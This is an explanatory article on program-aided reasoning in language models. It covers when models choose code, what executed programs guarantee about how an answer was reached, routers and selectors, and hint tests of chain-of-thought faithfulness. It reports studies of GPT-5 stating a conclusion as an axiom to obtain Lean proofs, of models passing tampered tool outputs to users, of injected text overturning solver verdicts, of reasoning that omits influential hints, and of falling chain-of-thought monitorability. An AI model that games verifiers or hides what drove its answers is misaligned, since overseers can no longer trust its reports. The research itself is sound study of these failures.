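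The researchers examined 25 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions per task to see how the mix of prose and code varied. About 80% of the reasoning on zebra puzzles was in code, compared with about 20% on AIME problems and 10% on a creative task that asks for words as different from each other as possible. On a reading test about where people believe objects are, the model rarely used code. Nobody had set these shares, although the examples in the prompt came from the same task and may have influenced them. Labeling a whole AIME question as either prose or code would lose information, since much of the work is reasoning in prose with an occasional calculation.

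### Scoring the choice apart from the answer

The correctness of an answer does not show whether the model chose well. The model may answer correctly after using a tool it didn't need, or choose well and then make a mistake in carrying out the choice. *AdaptMMBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the choice separately from the correctness of the answer. It has 1,420 questions about images, and its tools zoom in, rotate the image or change its contrast.

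The model first answers each question without tools. The benchmark labels tools as unnecessary for that model if the answer is right and as needed if it is wrong, so the same question can have different labels for different models. The model then answers again with the option of using tools. The benchmark compares its decision about whether to use them with the label, regardless of whether the second answer is correct.

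The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP counts questions where the model needed a tool and used one, and FN those where it needed one but didn't use it. FP counts questions where it used a tool unnecessarily, and TN those where it neither needed nor used one. A score of 1 means every decision matches the label, and 0 means they are no better than chance. A model that always uses tools scores 0, however many questions it answers correctly. The table gives the counts for 1,300 of the questions.

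| Model | Needed and used (TP) | Needed, not used (FN) | Not needed, but used (FP) | Not needed, not used (TN) | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 482 | 50 | 392 | 376 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 286 | 90 | 437 | 487 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 284 | 17 | 703 | 296 | 0.24 |
| DeepEyes | 662 | 0 | 638 | 0 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 has the highest score, but it used tools on about half of the questions it could answer without them. Gemini 3 Pro was worse at choosing and did so on 70%, even though it answered 77% of the questions correctly without tools, compared with 59% for GPT-5. Across all the models tested, Zhang and colleagues found only a weak relation between the MCC and final accuracy.

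One reason is that the MCC treats both kinds of mistake alike. An unnecessary zoom takes time but seldom spoils the answer, while skipping a tool that the model needs may make the answer wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly zoomed when they didn't need to. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in 2024, when it multiplied medium-sized numbers in prose instead of using Code Interpreter and got them wrong.

The labels are also imperfect. If a model fails without tools, the tools may not help either, but the benchmark still counts using them as the correct choice. The selection success rate avoids this problem by counting only questions that exactly one method gets right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were frontier models in 2025 but have since been superseded. The tools in this test work on images, so the scores show how well the models judged when they needed help with a picture and are only indirect evidence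 of how well they choose between prose and a program.

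## What does a program guarantee about how an answer was reached?

Besides accuracy, one reason to prefer a program is that the reader can see which calculation produced the answer, whereas a model may reach its answer in a different way from the one its prose describes. But the program covers only some of the steps between the question and the answer the user reads.

### What execution guarantees

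A program-aided system has up to three steps. A model translates the question into a program, an interpreter or solver runs it, and the system reports the result. If the system returns the output unchanged, as PAL does, the guarantee is

answer = output of the displayed program.

This assumes that the interpreter works properly, that the displayed program is the one that ran, and that the program uses no random numbers or outside data. Anyone can then predict what a change to the code will do. In the faulty program for Mia's marbles, changing `given_later` from 4 to 6 raises the answer from 18.67 to 21.33. Leaving it at 4 and replacing the last line with `answer = before_that * 3 / 2` gives the correct answer, 21.

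Unlike a program, a chain of thought written in prose doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from it. Lyu and colleagues point out that a user can therefore correct a mistake in the chain, have the model write a new answer, and still get a wrong one.

Lyu and colleagues claim that executing the code guarantees a faithful explanation of the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Logic-LM* adds the condition that the model must have formulated the problem correctly. The faulty marble program meets Lyu and colleagues' standard but fails this condition, because it misstates the question.

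Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful explanation: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Together, these require the explanation to identify everything that causally affects the answer and correctly describe how these factors combine. Code meets this standard for the calculation, except for any lines that don't affect the result. But it is an incomplete account of the whole process because it leaves out why the model wrote that program.

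The guarantee also doesn't cover comments written alongside the code. In Faithful CoT, a system built by Lyu and colleagues, English comments split the question into smaller ones and list the earlier results each step needs. The interpreter ignores these comments, and nothing forces the code to match them. When the researchers rejected solutions whose code didn't use exactly the results the comments listed, accuracy fell on most of the five arithmetic test sets. Someone who reads only the comments may therefore see different steps from the ones the interpreter ran.

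### The step from question to program

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation step remains opaque. They had people with programming experience check whether solutions that reached the right answer did so through sound steps. The reviewers judged 92.0% of the solutions to arithmetic problems fully correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge.

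The StrategyQA percentages fit 22 correct solutions out of 33, so the sample was small, and the reviewers made some mistakes, but the failures were real. For example, when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the system correctly answered yes, although one of its steps stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. An interpreter runs a program whether or not its facts are true, and on a yes-or-no question a flawed solution still has a good chance of reaching the right answer.

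### Writing the conclusion into the program

A model may also work out the answer first and then write a program that returns it. In the extreme case, its program for Mia's marbles would be the single line `answer = 21`. The guarantee would still hold, because the program outputs 21, but the code would not show how the model got that number.

Codex, the model that Lyu and colleagues used, is unlikely to have often worked out the answer first and then written it into the program. Without an interpreter to run its code, it got only 21.5% of GSM8K right, in line with Gao and colleagues' finding, so for most questions it probably had no correct answer to write in. Newer models solve nearly all such questions in prose, and those that reason at length may have the answer before they write any code.

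In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for a similar problem in logic. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 problems, 203 of them from FOLIO, to translate and prove in Lean. Lean is a proof checker that confirms whether a conclusion follows from stated axioms, which here are the model's translations of the premises. It cannot check whether those axioms match the English, so a model could get a valid proof by adding a convenient axiom, or even by listing the conclusion as one.

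When the models translated and proved in a single pass, the researchers found no systematic gaming of this kind. The models usually reported that they could not decide a problem instead of forcing a proof, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. The researchers then told the models which answer to prove, and in one version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified 124 errors from the single-pass runs and found unfaithful translations in 17 of the 49 made with the hint and 12 of the 75 made without it. The hint may have encouraged distortion, but the numbers are small and the classification was not fully reliable.

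Separating the two tasks produced more fabrication. In this version, the model first wrote the axioms and the conclusion, then had to supply a proof without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases analyzed, it stated the conclusion as an axiom. In another 17, it added common-sense facts, which are easier to defend. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with additions took more proof attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31), which suggests that it added axioms after failing to prove the conclusion without them.

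A system can catch such additions by comparing the axioms before and after the proof, but this check misses distortions in the original translation. In one FOLIO problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that connects Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to find a proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula, so the proof was trivial.

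DeepSeek-R1's reasoning includes the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial. Its answer, "true", was correct, and neither Lean nor the model that checked the translation found anything wrong. The prose reasoning was more informative here than the verified proof.

### When a model reports the result

The guarantee can also fail after the program has run, when the model reports the result. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* tests this step alone by giving five small open models a logical formula and a solver's verdict on whether any combination of true and false values satisfies it. The researchers had checked every verdict independently, and the models only had to report it.

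Under neutral conditions, 4 of 240 reports contradicted the verdict, all of them from Llama 3.1 8B. With added text that misleadingly disputed the verdict, 295 of 480 reports (61%) contradicted it. A warning not to trust such text reduced this to 68 (14%), but one message written to get around the warning succeeded 43% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B never contradicted the verdict when a user pressed it to, but did so in 91% of the cases with misleading text.

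In more than half of the contradictory reports, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Checking only that the report contains the right verdict would miss these errors. The largest model had 20 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to leading models. The neutral results also suggest that reporting errors are rare in ordinary use. The risk is greater when a system reads documents that other people can alter.

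A fixed rule can remove the problem by converting the verdict into the answer without a model. This works well for yes-or-no questions but is harder when a result needs interpretation, as when Logic-LM has to turn a numbered list of vehicles into the sentence that the convertible is the oldest. It uses rules for some results and a language model for others. In TIR, the model always writes the answer itself, so the answer lacks PAL's guarantee even if every program ran correctly.

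### Code in place of an argument

Some questions need more than a correct calculation. One example is whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A program that tests n from 0 to 39 finds only primes and might return "yes". The program would accurately show how that answer was reached, but the argument is bad, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Even when a search finds the right answer, it may not show why the answer holds for the cases it didn't test.

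In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model had judged Python useful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without a code interpreter. GPT-5 then compared correct solutions and picked the one whose reasoning had fewer errors. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 picked the solution with code.

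| Model | Accuracy without code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Reasoning with code preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 47.6 |

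Code raised average accuracy by 5.5 points, but the judge preferred the reasoning without code for five of the seven models. Solutions with code omitted 48.8% of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 46.2% for solutions without code. Their remaining errors were less often in arithmetic and more often in logic or unsupported assumptions.

The average decline is modest, and the two exceptions, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, are the models that gained the most accuracy from code. Code therefore doesn't have to weaken the argument. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the disadvantage grew as models ran code more often, which they attribute to greater reliance on the tool. Harder problems may also need more runs, so the number of runs may not be the cause. They manually checked the solutions that their measures marked as high-risk and found that code replaced reasoning in about 55%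 of them.

These solutions mix prose and code, so the experiment doesn't measure pure program-aided answers. The same problem can arise in those, though, because PAL guarantees only that the answer came from the program. The calculation is usually all the justification a reader needs for a bill or a date, but it may not be enough for a claim about every whole number.

### How faithful is prose reasoning?

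Researchers often test prose reasoning by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier evaluation with the same kinds of hint, published in 2025 by a different Chen and colleagues, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Across Young's models, it was 53.9% for hints that appealed to what the user believed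 and 35.5% for hints about consistency.

A user who reads only a model's final answer would miss most of the acknowledgments. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. The models weren't necessarily hiding anything, since final answers are often shorter. The exact rates also depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

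An explanation that leaves out an influential hint isn't necessarily false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that the model may have had too little room to write everything down. But problems also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Their reasoning for at least one of those answers must be wrong, and it may be a justification for an answer they would have given anyway.

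Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for concepts that were active inside models both when the models reasoned in prose and when they answered directly. The researchers removed these concepts and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Some concepts that mattered to the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

The faithfulness of a model's reasoning seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points to evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. On easy questions, a model may have settled on its answer long before it stops writing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning to difficulty, by inserting errors into the reasoning and measuring their effect on what follows.

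Hint tests do not show that programs would do better. If a hint led a model to write a different program, the answer would still equal the program's output, and the code might not mention the hint. Hint tests measure what influenced the model, which a program's guarantee does not cover.

### Testing prose as a program

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) tested whether a model's prose steps predict its answer when a number in the question changes. The method extracts the equations from the prose and replaces their numbers with variables, which turns the solution into a small program. It then changes one number in the question, runs the program to predict the model's answer, and asks the model the new question.

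In one GSM8K question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In its solution, Llama 2 7B multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get $82 instead of $18. With the price raised to $5, the same steps would give $205, but the model answered $450. The steps in the first solution therefore can't have produced both answers.

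Hegde first checked, on 1,500 solutions to training questions, whether the extracted steps gave the true answer to the changed question. They did for 77.9% of correct solutions and 7.2% of wrong ones, so correct solutions usually contained a procedure that worked with other numbers. The check does not show that the model would follow that procedure itself.

Across 847 test questions, the steps predicted the model's new answer for 54.5% of correct solutions and 16.4% of wrong ones. With an executed program, the prediction is always correct as long as the program stays the same. But these percentages make prose look somewhat more unfaithful than it is. The model got only 28.6% of the changed questions right, so it may have followed the same plan but made a mistake carrying it out. Llama 2 7B is also a weak, old model, and a better one would probably be more consistent.

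The wrong solutions also show that an interpreter can do little about a bad plan. In 67.1% of the model's failed first attempts, every equation was true, so running those equations in Python would have given the same wrong answer.

### What reading prose can still reveal

A prose solution can be useful even if it doesn't fully describe how the model reached its answer. In Hegde's test, when the steps correctly predicted the model's answer to the changed question, the original answer was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% for all questions. A failed prediction was weaker evidence, because predictions also failed for nearly half of the correct solutions.

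Reading the reasoning can also reveal misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, argues that most practical uses don't require the reasoning to be completely faithful, as long as it contains enough evidence of the behavior being monitored. DeepSeek-R1's remark about the trivial theorem is such evidence, and the finished proof contained no sign of it.

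As models change, their written reasoning may become less useful as evidence of how they reached an answer. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning, compared with previous models. If the reasoning behind a program becomes harder to interpret, executing the program would still guarantee the calculation but would not replace the information the reader loses.

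## Does the guarantee survive the selection step?

PAL guarantees that its answer equals the displayed program's output and that nothing else affected the answer once the model had written that program. With a router, the first guarantee can hold while the second fails, because a prose solution or another model call may have helped select the program's answer over a different one.

| Router | When the answer equals a program's output | What else the answer depends on | Effect of editing the program |
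|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-solution routing | When the router chose a program | Nothing, once the router has chosen | The answer changes with the output |
| Fallback | When the program ran | Whether the program runs | The answer changes with the output, unless the edit breaks the program |
| Switching after a check of the answer | When a program passed the check | A check that a model wrote | The program may fail the check and lose its place to another method |
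| Post-solution selection | When the methods agree or the selector picks the program | The prose solution and the selector's judgement | The system may return the prose answer |
| Agreement voting | When a program gave the winning answer | All the other votes | Often none |
| Tool-integrated reasoning (TIR) | When the model copies the output | The prose that the model writes last | The model may follow the new output or overrule it |

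Pre-solution routing preserves the guarantee whenever it chooses a program, because the choice depends only on the question and later changes to the program can't affect it. But it may rarely choose programs. Han and colleagues' best routers chose them for 41% of the FOLIO questions and at most 6% of the MATH questions.

Falling back to a prose answer when the program fails preserves the guarantee almost as well as PAL does. If a user edits the program and it still runs, the answer changes exactly as it would in PAL. But if the edit breaks the program, for instance by deleting the line that defines `marbles_left`, the system returns a prose answer with no guarantee. In XoT, the switching system of Liu and colleagues, programs or equations supplied 85% of the final answers on GSM8K, but the system chose which of them to accept partly by checking an assertion written by the model.

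When a system chooses by vote, no single derivation determines the answer. Suppose a prose solution, a program and a set of equations give 21, 18.67 and 21 for Mia's marbles. The vote returns 21, and would still do so if the program were corrected or deleted. The system could display the equations as its working, since they lead to 21. But if the prose solution had also given 18.67, the vote would have returned 18.67, even with the same equations.

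### Mia's marbles through two routers

Suppose that the model now writes a correct program for Mia's question:

```python
marbles_left = 10
given_later = 4
before_that = marbles_left + given_later
answer = before_that * 3 / 2
```

In a system with pre-solution routing, the router has already chosen a program, and the answer is 21. If a user changes `given_later` to 6, the answer becomes 24, as it would in PAL.

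A system with post-solution selection also generates a prose solution, which gives 21 too. Because the answers agree, the system returns 21 without using a selector. If the user then makes the same edit, the program returns 24, and a model has to choose between the two answers. It is given the question, in which Mia gives away 4 marbles, along with a prose solution that uses 4 and a program that uses 6. A competent selector picks the prose solution, so the user gets 21 again.

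If a program is edited so that it no longer fits the question, the selector is meant to choose the chain-of-thought answer instead. But this also means that the program alone never determined the answer.

Part of the guarantee survives even if the selector picks the faulty program, which returns 18.67, over the prose solution. The answer still equals the output of the displayed code, and a reader can follow every step to the mistake in the last line. But the code doesn't show why the user got 18.67 instead of 21, because the selector's choice was made outside it.

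### What happens when researchers edit the steps

No one appears to have published an experiment that edits a program and then passes it back through a router. The analysis so far is therefore based on how these systems work, not on measurements of faithfulness after routing. The closest evidence comes from systems without a router.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write structured intermediate steps, such as a grading checklist, before giving a decision. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the steps into the decision, so every edit to the steps implies exactly one new decision. They then edited the steps and asked for the decision again. On three of the four benchmarks, the share of consistent cases fell by roughly 20 percentage points when the decision had to match the steps after the edit as well as before it.

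One of the tasks resembles the marbles example. The model gets a short Python function and an input, writes down each variable's value as the function runs, and states the result. The researchers then change one of those values. Qwen3-235B's result matched its own list of values in 74% of cases, but it matched both before and after the edit in only 16%. Somov and colleagues conclude that capable models skip the list and work out the result from the function itself, which is still in the prompt. A selector is in a similar position because it can see the original question when it judges an edited program.

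The models also followed edits that introduced a mistake more readily than edits that corrected one. If selectors behave the same way, a user has less influence when correcting a step than when adding an error to one.

In a further experiment, eight of the models had to pass the edited steps to a tool, and the tool's result counted as the answer. The gap fell below 3 points in most cases, though two small models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points on the grading task. This supports the guarantee for a program whose output goes straight to the user, but the experiment included no competing prose solution for a selector to choose instead.

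A test of selectors could borrow from *RFEval* (2026), which gives a model altered reasoning and checks whether its position then changes. Researchers could change one number in each program the selector accepted, rerun the selection with the same question and prose solution, and count how often the final answer matches the altered program's output. PAL would score 100%. A good selector should score low because it would reject programs that no longer fit the question. A selector can improve accuracy only by overruling programs, so the program alone can't determine the answer in a system that benefits from one.

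### When the model writes the final answer

TIR gives the interpreter's output to the model, which can use it or ignore it. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, had a language model audit more than 32,000 such solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong ones contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept to its own reasoning. One problem asked for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The program correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18. Cases like this, where the model ignored a correct output, made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four test sets.

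Models also accept outputs that they should reject. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and secretly changed the numbers that the code interpreter returned. When the changes were moderate, at most doubling or halving a number and sometimes reversing its sign, the models gave the altered value as their final answer in 35.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, and averaged 21.5% on GSM-Hard. Some models questioned the output in their reasoning and even stated the correct value, but still gave the user the altered one without a warning.

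PAL would have passed on the altered value every time. The models that resisted it protected the user from a broken interpreter, but interpreters seldom break, and a model that can override the interpreter can also discard a correct result. So even when the transcript contains an executed program, the answer may not have come from it. *CodeV* (2025) calls tool use "decorative" when it appears in the reasoning without affecting the answer. Its training method, for questions about images, rewarded faithful tool calls as well as correct answers, and the trained model used tools faithfully about 1.3 to 2 times as often as other tool-using models.

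Xu and colleagues tried to improve the model's judgement without retraining it. They measured how confident the model was, on average, in each piece of the code it wrote. If the confidence was above a threshold, they told the model to accept the output. Otherwise, they told it to think again. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points, but it doesn't restore the guarantee because the model still writes the answer itself.

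### Programs kept because they agree

A selector can also make agreement between a program and a prose answer weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose a model has reached a wrong answer in prose, and each program it writes has a 20% chance of returning the same wrong answer. If the system writes one program and accepts it whatever its output, the two answers match 20% of the time. If it writes up to ten independent programs and keeps the first that matches, it finds a match with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

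The reader then sees a program that runs and returns the stated answer. The guarantee holds for that program, since its output is 21, or 18.67, or whatever answer the model had already produced. But the system kept the program because its output matched that answer, so the program serves as a justification after the fact. The reader does not see the discarded programs, most of which would have contradicted the answer.

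The effect should be mild in Zhao and colleagues' procedure, which generates only one program per question and in most runs doesn't show the selector the program's output. A capable selector can still work out the output from short code, or solve the question itself and pick the solution that matches its own answer. Showing the selector the output, as eMoT does, makes this easier. The effect would be strongest in a system that keeps rewriting a program until it matches the prose.

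Agreement can be good evidence that an answer is correct, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system reached that answer.

In Canoğlu and Qara's hybrid system, a theorem prover accepted 93% of the individual steps that the models proposed on three of the four test sets. But the system never overrules a model's verdict of true or false, and the prover changed the final answer in only 378 of 4,085 runs (9%). Most users would therefore see the model's own verdict next to a list of steps that the prover had accepted, and might mistake the whole answer for a proof. Canoğlu and Qara do not assume that the accepted steps explain the model's internal reasoning.

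### The selector's stated reason

There are good reasons to doubt that the selector's explanation fills the gap that the program leaves, even if the choice between solutions is part of how the system reached its answer. In Zhao and colleagues' prompt, the model names its choice before explaining it. They also show a case in which ChatGPT chose correctly but explained the choice incorrectly.

In that example, Courtney reports that 48 people attended a concert, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The prose solution subtracts 20% from 48, gets 38.4 and rounds it to 38. The program divides 48 by 1.2 and gets the correct answer, 40. ChatGPT picked the program on the grounds that the prose solution had rounded unnecessarily. GPT-4 also picked the program, and correctly identified the subtraction as the mistake.

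A correct explanation may not be the real reason for a choice either. On the discordant questions, swapping the order of the two solutions changed over half of Codex's choices, at least 10% of ChatGPT's and at least 7% of GPT-4's. The text of both solutions stayed the same, so an explanation that mentions only their content can't account for those choices. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses "rationalization bias" to mean giving persuasive explanations that cite features that did not cause the model's decision. The paper proposes changing an irrelevant cue and checking that neither the decision nor the explanation changes, a test that would suit selectors.

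*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) scores explanations separately from verdicts. An explanation passes if it correctly names a specific, substantive difference between the answers and fails if it only calls one better. GPT-4's explanation of the concert question should pass, and ChatGPT's should fail. The test can filter out empty or mistaken explanations, but it can't show that a valid one caused the choice.

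Whether a judge's verdict stays the same when the two answers swap order may be a better sign that it is right than the judge's explanation. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same in both orders, but on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed. An overseer could therefore treat a verdict that changes with the order as little better than chance, however good its explanation looks.

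### How many answers match an executed program?

Zhao and colleagues' figures allow an estimate of program coverage, the share of final answers that equal the output of an executed program. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, both methods were right on 91.5% of the questions, so the returned answer matched the program's output whichever method the selector chose. Exactly one method was right on another 5.6%, and the selector chose the program on 39.7% of those, which adds 2.2 percentage points. Coverage is therefore at least 93.7%.

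It may be higher, because the selector may also have returned a program's answer on some of the questions that both methods got wrong. The table gives the minimum for each model, the maximum if all of those answers matched a program, and the accuracy that selection added over programs alone.

| Selector | Both methods right | Program chosen when only one was right | Minimum coverage | Maximum coverage | Accuracy gain over programs alone |
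|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 54.4% | 22.4% | 76.8% | 95.3% | 3.2 points |
| ChatGPT | 70.6% | 1.9% | 72.5% | 83.1% | 3.4 points |
| GPT-4 | 91.5% | 2.2% | 93.7% | 96.6% | 1.6 points |

These figures use the order of solutions that gave each model its best accuracy. With the prose solution first, Codex's minimum coverage would have been 62.0%, so the prompt's layout affects how many answers are backed by a program. ChatGPT's figures are again approximate.

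The last column can be read as the accuracy lost by using only programs. A developer using GPT-4 could have had complete coverage by giving up 1.6 points of accuracy, or about 21 of the 1,319 questions. The loss was about twice as large for Codex and ChatGPT.

High coverage can be misleading. When the two methods agree, the answer automatically matches a program, so the answers without a matching program all fall on questions where the methods disagree. With GPT-4, the system returned the prose answer on about 45 of the 74 questions that exactly one method got right. With ChatGPT, it did so on about 90% of such questions.

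The questions on which the methods disagree are also the ones where an answer most needs checking. When GPT-4's methods agreed, the answer was right at least 96.9% of the time. When they disagreed, the system was right between 48% and 73% of the time, depending on how often two wrong answers matched. An overseer who reviews only disputed answers would find a program behind a much smaller share of them than the overall 93.7%.

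### Labelling each answer

A system that routes between methods can report which one produced each answer with almost no extra work. When the system selects after both methods have produced a solution, a useful label would show whether the two agreed, the program was chosen over the prose answer, or the prose answer was chosen over the program. Displaying the rejected solution as well would let the reader judge the choice without relying on the selector's explanation.

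*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) gives a stricter rule for such labels. Its system translates computer programs through several formal languages until a solver can answer a question about them. Each translation has a grade for how far it can be trusted, and a chain gets the grade of its weakest step. In a program-aided answer, the weakest step is usually the model's translation of the question, so a label that reads "computed by a program" shouldn't suggest that anyone has verified the whole answer.

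Kirsch also counts agreement between routes as extra evidence, but only if the routes developed independently. In the paper's main example, one translator follows a processor's written manual and the other follows a formal model of the same processor. A prose solution and a program from one language model are not independent in this way, because the same model interpreted the question for both.

Some answers can be tested whichever method produced them. In XoT, for example, an assertion can test the number of Mia's marbles. Kirsch's system tests any answer that consists of a concrete case by running that case in the original program. A word problem has no original program to run, so somebody still has to read the story correctly.

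Labels can have more than two levels. *CPUNeSy* (2026) records which premises each conclusion depends on, and checks each inference separately from its premises. In Canoğlu and Qara's system, the share of steps that the prover accepts indicates how far to trust the model's verdict. On ProofWriter, the model's verdicts were right 91.3% of the time when the prover had accepted every step, and 65.5% when it had accepted only some. The difference was smaller on FOLIO (87.4% against 78.5%) and ProverQA (65.3% against 57.1%).

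However, a label can't make a derivation readable. Wang and colleagues report that SSR, their system for logic questions, sometimes reaches a correct conclusion without producing a coherent chain of reasoning for it.

### Choosing only among programs

Another remedy is to keep the selection step but remove prose answers from it. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic questions. For each question, the model drafts 20 plans in prose and turns each into a program for a solver, with up to two repairs if the program fails to run. The solver then works out which answer options satisfy the program. These questions have exactly one correct option, so the system discards any program that no option satisfies or that more than one does. It then takes a vote among the remaining programs' answers, or abstains if no programs remain.

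With 20 programs per question and the discarding step, GPT-4 answered 78.4% of the 230 law school admission questions in AR-LSAT correctly, compared with 35.1% for chain of thought. Without the discarding step, a vote over 20 programs got 45.1%. With one program per question, the program survived for 43.3% of the questions, and the surviving programs were right 84.1% of the time. With 20 programs, at least one survived for 91.7% of the questions, and accuracy on those questions was 85.5%. Most of the benefit of writing more programs therefore came from answering more questions.

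When coverage is high, abstaining instead of falling back to prose loses much less accuracy. The table compares the two policies on AR-LSAT, with abstentions counted as errors. CLOVER is an earlier system that translates sentences into logic piece by piece. The last column is calculated from the difference between the two policies.

| System | Program coverage | Program answers right | Overall, abstaining | Overall, with prose fallback | Fallback answers right |
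|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | 32.6% | 60.0% | 19.6% | 43.0% | 35% |
| CLOVER, GPT-4o | 59.7% | 78.3% | 46.8% | 62.8% | 40% |
| Draft-and-Prune, GPT-4 | 91.7% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 80.7% | 27% |
| Draft-and-Prune, GPT-4o | 89.6% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 82.8% | 46% |

Abstaining would cut accuracy by more than half for *Logic-LM* and by 2 to 5 points for Draft-and-Prune. The table also shows why developers should report accuracy separately for each route. Draft-and-Prune's 80.7% with GPT-4 combines program answers that were right 85.5% of the time with prose answers that were right about 27% of the time. The prose rate is rough because it comes from only about 19 questions, but on those questions the fallback replaced abstentions with about 5 right answers and 14 wrong ones. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one is better off without the fallback.

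The method uses a lot of computation. With GPT-4o, 20 programs took about 125,000 tokens per question, and 20 prose answers took about 40,000. However, five programs took about 31,000 tokens and scored 64.0%, compared with 38.4% for a vote over the 20 prose answers.

Stronger models have less accuracy to gain from the method. With ten programs per question, it raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 83.0% to 93.8%. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% with a single chain of thought and 95.4% with programs, and a program supplied the answer to 99.1% of the questions. A developer using a model like Kimi-K2.5 can therefore have nearly complete coverage while losing almost no accuracy.

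The selection effect should also be weaker here. The discarding step keeps a program only if exactly one option satisfies it, whichever option that is, so it can't favour an answer the model was already likely to give. The vote does favour popular answers, and it means no single program determines the result. But every program on the winning side leads to the returned answer, so the system can display any of them.

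Some wrong answers still come with a program that passed every test. Ni and colleagues analysed 51 failures with GPT-4. The system abstained on 19 of these questions. On 16, all the surviving programs were wrong, and on the other 16, wrong programs outvoted a correct one. The system therefore got 32 of the 211 questions it answered wrong, each with an executable program that pointed to exactly one option.

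The discarding step accounts for most of the gain on AR-LSAT, and it depends on the questions being multiple choice. A program for a word problem normally returns exactly one number, right or wrong, so the faulty program for Mia's marbles would pass. A system for such questions would need a different test, such as requiring a whole number of marbles.
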